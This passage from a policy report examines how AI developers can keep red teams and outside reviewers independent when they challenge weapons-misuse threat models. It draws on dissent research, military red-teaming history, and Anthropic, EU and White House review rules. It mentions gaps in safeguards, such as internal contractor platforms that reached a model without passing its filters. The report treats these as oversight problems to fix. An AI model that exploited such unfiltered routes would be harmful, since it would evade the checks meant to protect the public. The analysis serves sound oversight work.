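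People who really disagree seem to do better still. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position they had to argue, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real view. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than all three. An earlier experiment may explain why, since a devil's advocate in it mostly led people to think of more reasons for their original view, while a sincere dissenter led them to consider other possibilities.

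*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups initially agreed on an option and others were split. Some groups also used a devil's advocate procedure. Real disagreement did more than the procedure to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, presumably because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague disagrees.

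The two sets of results are compatible because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no advocate, while Nemeth and colleagues compared them with sincere dissenters. None of these experiments involved experts reviewing a long technical argument over several weeks. A group that searches more widely also won't necessarily find the flaw. Still, a developer setting up an internal challenge team can take some guidance from these experiments.

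A developer should look for employees who already doubt a premise before assigning anyone to doubt it. A manager could privately ask staff which of the five premises they believe least, then give each premise to someone who distrusts it. But an official role may weaken even a sincere critic. In the 2001 experiment, advocates who believed what they were arguing still did worse than ordinary dissenters, perhaps because colleagues could attribute their objections to the role. An employee who really thinks that one long conversation would be enough for a novice should therefore say that this is their own opinion.

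Assigned criticism may also make a company too confident. If the people who wrote a threat model answer a colleague's scripted objections and come away with better arguments for what they already thought, the exercise has made them more confident in their assumptions without testing them. The company could later report, truthfully, that an internal team had challenged those assumptions.

When no sincere dissenter is available, it may help to have someone work harder at arguing the opposing case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that, after choosing a stock to buy, requires a memo explaining why the choice is wrong. The writer spends several days on the memo and then has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth thinks this comes close to sincere dissent, because people who seriously argue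 against themselves begin to see the drawbacks. This is an expert's opinion about one company, not an experimental result, but a developer could easily try it.

Nemeth argues in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that dissent broadens other people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. An employee who wrongly insists that some route to the model lacks filters might still prompt colleagues to list every route.

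### Signs of capture

Captured reviewers can't report their own capture, so other people have to look for it in their work.

The clearest sign that a red team has come to share a central premise is a long run of findings that never address it. Someone could check by sorting the findings from a team's last several reviews by the premise each would change. If dozens concern test design and none concerns whether attackers need months of help, the team may have stopped questioning that premise. But the premise may also be sound, or the developer may have excluded it from the review, as OpenAI did with attackers' resources in METR's gpt-oss review. METR still raised the issue in a footnote, which a reviewer who had adopted the developer's assumptions would be unlikely to do.

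Asking the red team why it accepts the premise, and what evidence would change its mind, helps to show whether it has examined the premise or only adopted the developer's view. A reviewer who has thought about it will usually have their own answer, such as a laboratory study with novices, while a captured reviewer will tend to repeat the developer's reasons, often in the developer's words.

Another warning sign is a change of view without new evidence. The NRC's analysts dropped weapons from their list after the industry complained, and no new intelligence explained the change. By contrast, when METR downgraded its objection about Anthropic's training tasks, it said which scan results had persuaded it. Recording each withdrawn objection and the reason for withdrawing it would make unexplained changes easier to spot.

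A developer can give the same unredacted report to its regular red team and to a qualified newcomer who hasn't met the authors. The newcomer will raise some objections that the team answered long ago. The more worrying objections are those the team has never considered, or dismisses without being able to say when anyone last checked them.

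## Defence guidance on keeping red teams independent

Armed forces asked people to criticise their plans long before AI developers did, and several defence bodies have written down what tends to go wrong. Defence writers use "red team" for a group that challenges a plan. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserves "red cell" for a group that plays the enemy or another key player, which is a narrower job than challenging a threat model.

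### The Pentagon's record in 2003

The most detailed account is the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The Board is a committee of independent advisers to the US defense secretary. Its chairman wrote that the department's record with red teams was "mixed at best". The Board used "red team" broadly, to cover groups that imitate an adversary, devil's advocates, and panels of senior people who offer independent judgement.

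It traced much of the trouble to how hard it is to combine independence with interaction. The bureaucracy can capture a red team, and some teams give up their own independence by trying to work out what their sponsor really wants. A team that keeps its distance may be too far from the decision to influence it, or know too little about the programme to be more than "just another sideline critic". Some teams don't take the job seriously. Members of the Board's task force said they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams. A team that leaks its findings loses the confidence of the people who should act on them.

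To protect a red team's independence, the Board recommends "top cover", the support of someone senior enough to defend the team when it raises unwelcome issues. That person also makes sure that managers seriously consider the findings, even if they reject them. In return, the team has to deliver relevant work on time and keep it confidential. To keep the team relevant, the Board wants "robust interaction" with the planners, who should come away with a better plan and not feel that they have lost a contest. The Board thought an organisation's culture might matter more than these measures, and observed that the organisations most in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to one.

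The Board based this advice on its members' experience and a survey of existing teams, but didn't measure whether teams that met its conditions found more flaws. Its strongest example is a Navy programme that had been looking since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might put American missile submarines at risk. The programme had good people, stable funding, detailed knowledge of the submarines and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who had the power to order corrections.

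The agencies responsible for missile defence had tried two kinds of red team. Some worked out what countermeasures an enemy might use, with little contact with the engineers, and their results tended to have little effect on the programme. Others studied the system's weaknesses and its designers' assumptions about the threat, which required a constant exchange of detailed information. The Board's impression was that the agencies had found this exchange hard to sustain despite good intentions.

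The Countermeasures Hands-On Program, one of the distant teams, is a useful model for testing assumptions about attackers with modest means. It began after concerns were raised in a 1992 review that designers were neglecting crude countermeasures. For each project, about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees tried to design something that would defeat American missile defences, and often built it. They had no classified information about the defences and no special knowledge of countermeasures, and they used commercial software, standard machine tools and commercial electronics. The programme completed more than a dozen projects, and several of the devices flew in tests, but the Board couldn't tell whether it had much influence on missile defence.

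An AI developer could copy part of this. Its recruits could look for ways to reach a model without filters, though they couldn't build a pathogen. Such a team might have found Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms by applying for a job with a data-labelling vendor.

### How close to the planners

In 2016 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, which is non-binding guidance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the note makes independence from the main planners and the intelligence staff a prerequisite for success. It says red teams should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence. Even when both groups study the same problem, different people should review and approve each group's work. Otherwise, the institutional pressures that shape the intelligence analysts'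 conclusions would also shape the red team's.

At an AI developer, whoever writes the account of the likely attackers fills the role of the intelligence staff. A red cell that learned about attackers only from those colleagues would find it hard to challenge the assumption that attackers have modest means.

The note doesn't ask for isolation, though, since its stated purpose, quoted by Inside Defense, includes advice on how to "optimize the integration of red teams into joint functions and operations". Two articles in the Armed Forces Journal show how differently officers could interpret that aim. *Don’t box in the red team* (2012) argues that a team must be free to challenge the organisation it belongs to. It warns that doctrine writers might reduce red teaming to imitating the enemy and the local population, which would end independent teams. *A better way to use red teams* describes an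 imaginary command whose commander forms a red team with one member each from the operations, logistics and plans directorates. The planner is there to help the team influence decisions through the normal planning process. The planner would probably have more influence than an outsider, but might also have to criticise a plan that their own office wrote.

Britain has moved furthest towards letting planners challenge themselves. The third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) says an outside team has no stake in the plan and can bring fresh ideas and missing expertise, but takes time and money to set up, and planners may resent it. The handbook therefore concentrates on a "red team mindset", in which people routinely apply quick critical-thinking techniques to their own work, though it still has a part on formal red teams. The ministry has also kept separate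 challenge at the top, where an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives the defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

One of the Handbook's techniques for formal red teams would suit a misuse threat model. The reviewer marks the plan's explicit assumptions, then looks for unstated ones by searching for words such as "typically" and "experience has shown". For each assumption, the reviewer asks what evidence supports it, when it might be wrong and what would follow if it were, then rates it as supported, caveated or unsupported. An AI developer's staff could do this to their own threat model in an afternoon. The rating is the weak point, because someone who has believed for two years that novices need months of guidance will probably rate that assumption as supported.

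In the United States, separate red teams have declined without an official decision to abolish them. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, reports that the Army's red-team school closed in 2021 with no designated successor. Many commands kept cells that imitate the enemy but dropped the standing teams that questioned their own reasoning, an outcome close to the one feared in the 2012 article. Joint doctrine still encourages commanders to use red teams for independent review. Gerber, a RAND researcher who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, wants every planner to learn to test assumptions. Under this proposal, commands that plan continuously for high-stakes contingencies would keep permanent teams, while others could bring in reviewers when needed. An AI developer that issues a new risk report every few months looks more like the commands that would keep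 permanent teams.

Much of this disagreement is easier to settle if a developer decides separately whom the red team may talk to and who approves what it writes. Talking to the planners gives the red team facts, as it did in METR's sabotage review. The separate approval chains in the 2016 note address control over the text. They don't prevent capture, so it also matters who the members are and how often they are replaced.

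### The rules and the failures behind them

The guidance covers six practical matters. It names most of the failures in this table, and the rest follow fairly directly from its rules.

| Matter | Rule | Failure it guards against | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Answer to a senior person outside the programme under review | The programme's managers shape or bury the findings | Defense Science Board |
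| Membership | Mix subject experts with good analysts from other fields | Experts overlook what everyone in their field takes for granted | UK Ministry of Defence |
| Timing | Start before the organisation has spent heavily, but don't condemn a new idea too soon | Careers come to depend on the plan, or a promising idea dies early | Defense Science Board |
| Information | Set a clear question and give the team what it needs to answer it | The team criticises the wrong thing, and planners can dismiss it as uninformed | UK Ministry of Defence |
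| Protection | Give members a safe setting and press senior staff to allow dissent | Members hold back from criticising people who control their careers | Defense Science Board |
| Duty to respond | Show findings to the decision-maker and record why planners reject them | Findings arrive as optional briefings and change nothing | Gerber |

Officials at US Joint Forces Command told the Defense Science Board that they needed red teams earlier, before large sums "and therefore egos / careers" were committed to an idea. AI developers usually bring in outside reviewers in the last weeks before a release, when almost any serious objection would delay a product. Developers could have the threat model itself reviewed months earlier, since most of its premises don't depend on the new model's test scores.

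The UK Ministry of Defence recommends red teams of about six people, because it thinks that fewer than four lack variety and more than eight become hard to run. It also prefers forming a team for a particular project to keeping a standing one. The Navy's submarine programme is a counterexample, because it lasted for decades and its members could build up knowledge that a temporary team would have to learn from the planners. A standing team with rotating members may get some of the benefits of each.

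The Board shows why red team members need protection with the example of an engineer who joins a red team and has to challenge the chief engineer. The engineer has worked two levels below the chief engineer and will return to that position. The Board says the executive who set up the team must actively push other managers to tolerate dissent. This protection depends heavily on one executive's temperament. An AI developer could reduce that dependence by guaranteeing red team members their next job and having someone outside the challenged team write their performance reviews.

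The British Handbook advises red teams to be humble and sensitive, and to keep their conclusions fair and constructive, without avoiding hard truths. The advice on tone is courteous and practical, since planners won't give much information to a team they hate. But a reviewer who wants to soften a finding could cite that advice and leave out the part about hard truths.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

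In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined live troops with computer simulation and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. Early in the game, his side struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The controllers returned the ships to play. They later told his side to switch on air-defence radars where American forces could destroy them, and restricted its attacks on arriving troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained that the controllers had scripted the result.

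The Defense Science Board heard the opposing commander's concerns. It wrote that the command had billed the game as an experiment with some free play for the opposing force, but that the game was "more demonstration than experiment".

The command had a reasonable case for refloating the fleet, since thousands of troops were waiting to train and there were other ideas to test after the first battle. Restarting a game is fine if the organisers keep the first result and report what they changed. The Board understood that the exercise was supposed to include a record of when and why the controllers constrained the opposing force. Readers could have used that record to tell which American successes depended on the restrictions.

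Van Riper had much of what the guidance asks for. He was experienced and evidently imaginative, and because he had retired, the command couldn't hold back his promotion. But the controllers worked for the command that was developing the ideas under test, which breaks the rule about reporting lines. The game also came after the command had invested heavily in those ideas, which breaks the rule about timing. The case suggests that protecting a red team's members achieves little if the people whose ideas are being tested can change the rules of the game halfway through.

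The closest parallel in AI, though much milder, is a limit on scope, such as OpenAI's exclusion of attackers' resources from METR's gpt-oss review. A developer may need such limits to finish on time. It should then publish a list of what it didn't let the red team consider, because a team that wasn't allowed to assume a well-funded attacker hasn't shown that attackers lack funding.

### Team B

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts to challenge the agency's estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels. One studied air defence and another studied missile accuracy. The third and best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic objectives.

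Team B's members could read the classified intelligence behind the official estimate, a kind of access that most critics of AI developers lack. They didn't depend on the CIA for their careers, and nobody at the agency could tone down their conclusions. The panel, led by Richard Pipes, concluded that the agency had badly underrated Soviet ambitions and that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

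Several of the panel's specific warnings proved greatly overstated. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. When it found no evidence of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that American intelligence might have failed to recognise one already deployed, so almost no evidence could have reassured it.

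The selection of members explains a lot of this. For the Pipes panel, the organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was too optimistic. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. Its members were independent of the agency but already believed their case, and access to classified files gave them more material to support it.

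Team B made at least one reasonable criticism, that CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The Defense Science Board warns red teams against the same mistake, which it calls mirror imaging. The CIA's own forecasts of Soviet missile forces in this period also turned out to be too high, so the insiders weren't entirely right either.

The Board's report doesn't discuss the 1976 exercise, though it uses "team B" as a label for any group that offers an alternative interpretation. It does praise a similar exercise, the 1998 commission on ballistic missile threats, whose members saw the same data as the intelligence agencies, considered other paths that an adversary might take, and reached different conclusions. According to the Board, this was perhaps the outside red team with the greatest effect on how officials managed missile defence. But that effect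 is weak evidence of accuracy, and the 1976 Team B was influential too. There is also reason to treat the Board's praise with some caution, because the commission's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was the defence secretary to whom the Board was reporting in 2003.

A developer could make Team B's mistake in either direction. A panel of people who share Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier would probably find the developer's threat model too relaxed, while a panel that agreed with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably find it alarmist. The developer could truthfully call either panel independent and give it full access. Rules for choosing reviewers, such as Anthropic's, therefore need to address prior opinions as well as money.

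Reviewers could write down their estimates, and the evidence that would change them, before they see the company's files. If a reviewer's estimate is 5% both before and after reading a thousand pages, it may have been right from the start, but readers would know it hadn't changed. The review could also include people from both camps and publish their disagreement instead of an average. The Handbook's mix of experts and analysts from other fields might help as well, since a good analyst with no position on tacit knowledge has less to defend.

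### Findings that nobody had to answer

Gerber writes that Central Command's red team questioned two assumptions in the command's 2013 plans: that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

The planners didn't dismiss the team, and they acknowledged that events might turn out differently. But they had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an order, and no requirement to show decision-makers the alternatives. They also had little reason to complicate work that was already difficult. Gerber was on the team and may remember its successes better than its misses. The account is still useful because it describes warnings that changed nothing even though everyone behaved reasonably.

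Gerber proposes a remedy taken from the rules for American intelligence reports. Since a 2015 revision, these rules have required analysts to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Gerber would require planners to do the same with red-team findings. The UK Ministry of Defence puts the duty on the sponsor, who should be ready to accept and act on the findings. Gerber's version is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a written reason exists, and it lets planners reject a bad idea.

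Cyber red teams, which attack the Pentagon's networks to find weaknesses, had a similar problem, although their findings were much harder to dispute. In March 2020 the department's inspector general reported that its components didn't consistently fix the vulnerabilities those teams had found. According to the audit, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance*, this was because no organisation was responsible for making sure that components acted. Each component also staffed, trained and equipped its teams and prioritised their missions in its own way.

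One recommendation to US Southern Command is a detailed example of a duty to respond. The Department of Defense OIG wanted the command to rank every unfixed vulnerability by risk, deal with the high-risk ones immediately, and put anything it couldn't fix immediately on a plan with milestones that its leaders had approved. The federal website that tracks such audits lists this recommendation as still open, along with three about the number, training and tools of the teams, though the listing may be out of date.

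Nearly four years after the audit, the Department of Defense responded with a formal policy, *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), which took effect on 11 January 2024. It sets up a department-wide assessment programme and assigns responsibilities for it. Nextgov reports that it covers how the department prioritises the teams' missions, how they report, and who oversees the reduction of the risks they find. The policy formally addresses the gap in responsibility, but another audit would be needed to establish whether components now fix more of what the teams find.

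An objection to a threat model is harder to verify than a security hole in a network. If military units left proven holes open when no one was assigned to follow up, a developer that assigns no one will probably leave many of its red cell's objections unanswered.

### What depends on a commander's authority

A developer can adopt several of these rules without giving anyone new powers. It can set a clear question, bring the red team in early, choose members with different opinions, and log every restriction it places on them. It can also write down why it rejected an objection. OpenAI did something similar when it told METR why it hadn't adopted some of METR's recommendations for gpt-oss.

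Other rules work in the armed forces because the red team and the planners answer to the same commander, who can order the planners to open their files and reply. A chief executive has similar power over an internal team. But no one has that authority over both Anthropic and METR, or over both OpenAI and a microbiology professor. A contract or law therefore has to require the company to open its files and reply to an outside challenger, and the company usually has a strong say in the contract.

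Top cover is also less reliable in a company. A commander who protects a red team has a strong reason to want the truth, because ignoring a flaw in a war plan may lose the battle. If a developer underrates the danger of its model, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, while a delayed release costs the company money straight away. The chief executive may care a great deal about those people but has a weaker incentive to hear about the danger. Even with a commander's stronger incentive, the Central Command team's alternatives didn't get into the plans.

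The Board's rule on confidentiality needs the most adjustment for AI developers. A military red team that leaks may expose its own side's weaknesses to an enemy and lose the trust of the one person able to fix them. An AI developer similarly worries that a leak could reveal an unfiltered route to its model. But a general's red team normally has no duty to inform the enemy's intended victims, while customers, governments and the public have to decide how far to trust a developer's threat model. They can't do that if its critics share their findings only with the company.

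## Arrangements that try to combine access with independence

Anthropic, the European Union and the White House have each written rules that could serve some of the same functions as a commander's authority in the armed forces, and researchers have proposed stricter versions. One way to judge these rules and proposals is by which of the four steps towards a correction they strengthen: seeing a flaw, looking for it, reporting it plainly or acting on it.

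### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Under Anthropic's current policy, an outside reviewer reads almost the whole risk report, including passages redacted from the public version. Anthropic may withhold material only if the law forbids sharing it or if Anthropic must withhold it to protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering the reviewer's follow-up questions.

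Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. Reviewers also judge the redactions, including whether any of them bear on their disagreements. They can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, Anthropic could have vetoed the text.

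Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

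These rules deal well with money and personal ties, but hardly at all with habits of thought. They don't mention reviewers who helped build the tests behind a report or who made up their minds years ago. They call for expertise in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, especially in how such tests can mislead. METR fits that description, but a microbiologist who knows why novices fail in the laboratory does not. Anthropic may, however, divide a report among reviewers by subject.

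The bigger problem is that the policy requires a review only when two conditions are both met. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version must be so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Neither condition concerns weapons, so a model could greatly help a novice obtain one without triggering a compulsory review. The redaction condition would also have missed the contractor platforms, because Anthropic left them out of its February report rather than redacting them.

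Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to fill this gap by asking for an outside review of a report, or of one section, which Anthropic must then arrange. But the review can be private, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce it, so the public might never learn that the Trust had doubts about a weapons threat model.

Anthropic's own standard for known weapons could also mislead a reviewer. To meet it, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through its "product surfaces" or by stealing the model. A tool for contractors is hardly a product surface, and Anthropic asks for an argument that accounts for internal tools with fewer restrictions than its products only in its standard for automated research. A reviewer who checked a report against the weapons standard could therefore pass it while thousands of contractors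 used the model without filters. Anthropic could fix this by adding the requirement about internal tools to the weapons standard.

Anthropic's policy helps most with reporting, a fair amount with visibility, and least with making the company act. Outside reviewers get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board's, but it doesn't promise to respond to what reviewers write.

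### The European requirement

Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to test their most capable models for systemic risks and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too.

The code lets a developer skip outside tests in two cases. The developer can skip them for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

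The first exception avoids a lot of repeated work, but it can carry an old mistake forward. If a developer wrongly assumed that the filters covered every route to the earlier model, it may judge the new model equally safe on the same assumption. The other exception is most likely to matter in biology, where qualified testers are scarce. A developer that searched in good faith late in a busy year might find nobody.

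The code mainly improves the evidence about how much help a model gives, which testers can measure when they have access to the model. The testing requirement doesn't oblige them to dispute the developer's account of who the attackers are or to look for unfiltered products. The developer also chooses the evaluators, so those who want to be invited back are still under pressure to please it.

### Four levels of assurance

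Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator may use.

At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels they take less for granted and examine the company's systems and decision-making as a whole. An AAL-4 audit would rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks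 across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

An auditor who relied on Anthropic's description of its safeguards would have repeated the company's honest mistake about the contractor platforms, so reducing reliance on company statements is valuable even when the auditor has no reason to suspect dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover both internal uses of AI and public products, which would at least have put the platforms within the auditors' scope.

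They would let auditors define their own criteria and widen the scope when something unexpected turns up, which METR couldn't do in its gpt-oss review. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. For example, an auditor could write that a weapons rating holds only while every request to the model passes through the filters. If a new internal tool bypassed the filters, the rating would lapse, provided someone was monitoring the configuration.

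Of these arrangements, this scheme lets auditors see the most, including where the company hasn't looked. It is weaker at making developers act on what auditors find. Brundage and colleagues would have governments set up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. That body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but this would discipline auditors, not developers. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations, including METR, that would probably gain work if companies adopted the scheme.

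### The White House accord

The arrangement closest to taking effect came from Washington. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
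- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems found
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that hears from the internal and outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House said the companies had agreed to some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December.

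Each company will choose and hire its own auditor, and presumably pay it. The published descriptions don't mention a common fund, a list of approved auditors or anyone else with a say in the choice. By contrast, Anthropic's own policy requires the Trust's approval for the company's reviewers.

Threat models don't appear in those descriptions either. The auditor's task is to assess whether controls work. Someone checking biological safeguards could reasonably ask whether the filters run on every system, and might well have found the contractor platforms. But that auditor would have no obvious reason to ask whether an attacker needs months of guidance, because a filter can work as designed even if it was designed for the wrong attacker. A company could add its threat models to the auditor's contract, and the broader phrase "monitor model safety" would allow that.

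The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that companies must hire auditors by the end of December, with no deadline for the auditors to finish, but that the companies' minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January. An auditor hired on time could spend its first month without a standard to audit against. It might use that month to influence the standards, which would be useful but would leave it judging its own advice later.

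The board committee is the accord's best feature for a red cell, because it makes people outside management responsible for fixing problems. This resembles the defence rule that a red team should answer to someone senior outside the programme under review. But the companies promised only to "aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January, and the committee can push for fixes only to problems it learns about.

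Desai (2026), writing from within the audit industry in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody has defined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In Desai's example, a firm helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and independent checks on audit quality.

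Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and rules that demand accreditation would steer work towards firms like it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from the profession, lists protecting careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones among the benefits of a credible market. This commercial interest doesn't make the auditors wrong, and Brundage and colleagues, who come mostly from research organisations, ask for much the same rules. The interest matters more in deciding what counts as expertise. An accredited firm may be excellent at checking whether a control operates but have nobody who could say whether a novice can grow a virus. Desai accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are qualified to assess everything.

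*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some specialist evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. As with Team B, this is more an argument for mixing the people on a panel than for replacing them with accountants.

### Paying reviewers from a common fund

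An accord under which companies hire their own auditors raises the question of whether someone else should pay them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The simplest would be a fund that all the developers pay into and that pays reviewers a fixed fee.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough review costs $1 million and that six companies each need two a year. The fund would need $12 million a year, or $2 million from each company, which is very little for companies of their size.

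Who assigns the reviewers matters much more, which is partly why the Gujarat experiment paired central payment with random assignment. But random assignment needs enough teams to choose from. If only two teams are qualified to review a biological threat model, each will return to the same developer about every other time, and one of them may have written the tests.

The source of funding can also influence which questions critics study. If six developers controlled a fund, they might all prefer not to hear that one long conversation is enough to help a novice, because they would all need costlier safeguards. A charitable fund avoids this problem but may attract the criticism that Curi describes. Developers would find it harder to influence a compulsory levy collected by a government, although a minister could still change its priorities.

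A common fund could also make it easier to satisfy Anthropic's rule against reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A team paid by the fund would still depend on the industry's money, but no single company could end its funding.

Pooled funding strengthens plain reporting but does little else. In the worked example with invented numbers, conditions attached to access cut the outsider's chance of getting the hidden route corrected from 0.17 to 0.08. A fund could reverse the part of that drop caused by fear of losing future fees. The developer would still own the model and the files, so the outsider would still fear losing access unless the developer had also promised to open them to whichever reviewer the fund chose.

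### A two-stage design for a weapons threat model

Controlling when critics receive information can also protect their independence. A developer could have an outside red cell list flaws first from public documents and again after seeing internal information, while an internal cell works separately. A named official would then answer every finding in writing.

Anthropic's February threat model for known weapons could serve as an example. The outside cell starts with the public report and signs nothing. Within two weeks, it lists each flaw it finds, the premise affected, how serious the flaw seems and what evidence would change the cell's mind. The first list might include the untested claim that attackers need months of guidance, the unexplained threshold of 2.8 and the use of Opus 4's trial results to reason about later models. It could also include questions, such as which systems reach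 the model without passing through the filters. The cell leaves a dated copy with the Trust so that nobody can alter the list unnoticed.

In the second stage, the outsiders get the unredacted report, the list of exemption holders, the dates when staff found and fixed each jailbreak, and time with engineers. They also get a comparison of a week's requests to the protected models with the requests that the filters examined, which could have exposed the contractor platforms. Both counts need to come from the systems themselves, not from the company's documents.

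The outsiders then write a second list and give a reason for each objection they dropped or downgraded. Meanwhile, the internal cell makes its own list, and the two cells don't talk until both have finished.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to answer the findings, because that officer can change the report. But the officer also approves the report, so both the findings and the answers should go to the Trust. An answer could accept the finding and give a date for the change, reject it with evidence, or admit that nobody knows and say what would settle the question. The third may be the only honest answer for the premise about months of guidance, and the company would then have to justify a risk rating that relies on that premise.

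Comparing the lists would show more than either list alone:

| Where a flaw appears | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' first list and the internal list | The weakness is plain to everyone | Why nobody has fixed it |
| Outsiders' first list, not the internal one | Staff share the assumption, or know a fact that answers the objection | Whether outsiders drop it once they see the facts |
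| Outsiders' second list only | The public report hides it | Whether the company could safely publish more |
| Internal list only | Outsiders never got the relevant file, or couldn't interpret it | What the company handed over |

The second row is the most useful for detecting capture. If the outsiders read everything and still think one long conversation might be enough, and no insider raised the point, the insiders probably have a blind spot. If the outsiders drop the objection, readers can see which fact persuaded them.

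The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both cells missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose the outsiders find 12 flaws and the insiders find 10, with four on both lists. The insiders found a third of the outsiders' flaws, so if they found about a third of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The cells found 18 different flaws between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered.

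This works only if one cell finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Cells with similar training will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If the cells had eight flaws in common, the estimated total would be 15. They would have found 14 of these, so the threat model would look almost fully examined. Two captured teams would produce the same reassuring figure. The estimate is therefore best treated as the minimum number of flaws.

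The earlier invented numbers can illustrate how the steps would combine. Suppose the duty to answer doubles the chance that the company acts on an outside report, from 0.3 to 0.6. The outsiders' chance of getting the weak assumption corrected then rises from 0.21 to 0.42. Their chance with the hidden route rises from 0 to 0.34, or to 0.17 if the conditions of access halve the chance of a candid report. Those conditions can't reduce the 0.42, because the outsiders recorded the weak assumption before they agreed to any conditions, which is the main reason for making them write a list first. A duty to answer might achieve less than this, since an official can reject findings in writing as easily as ignore them.

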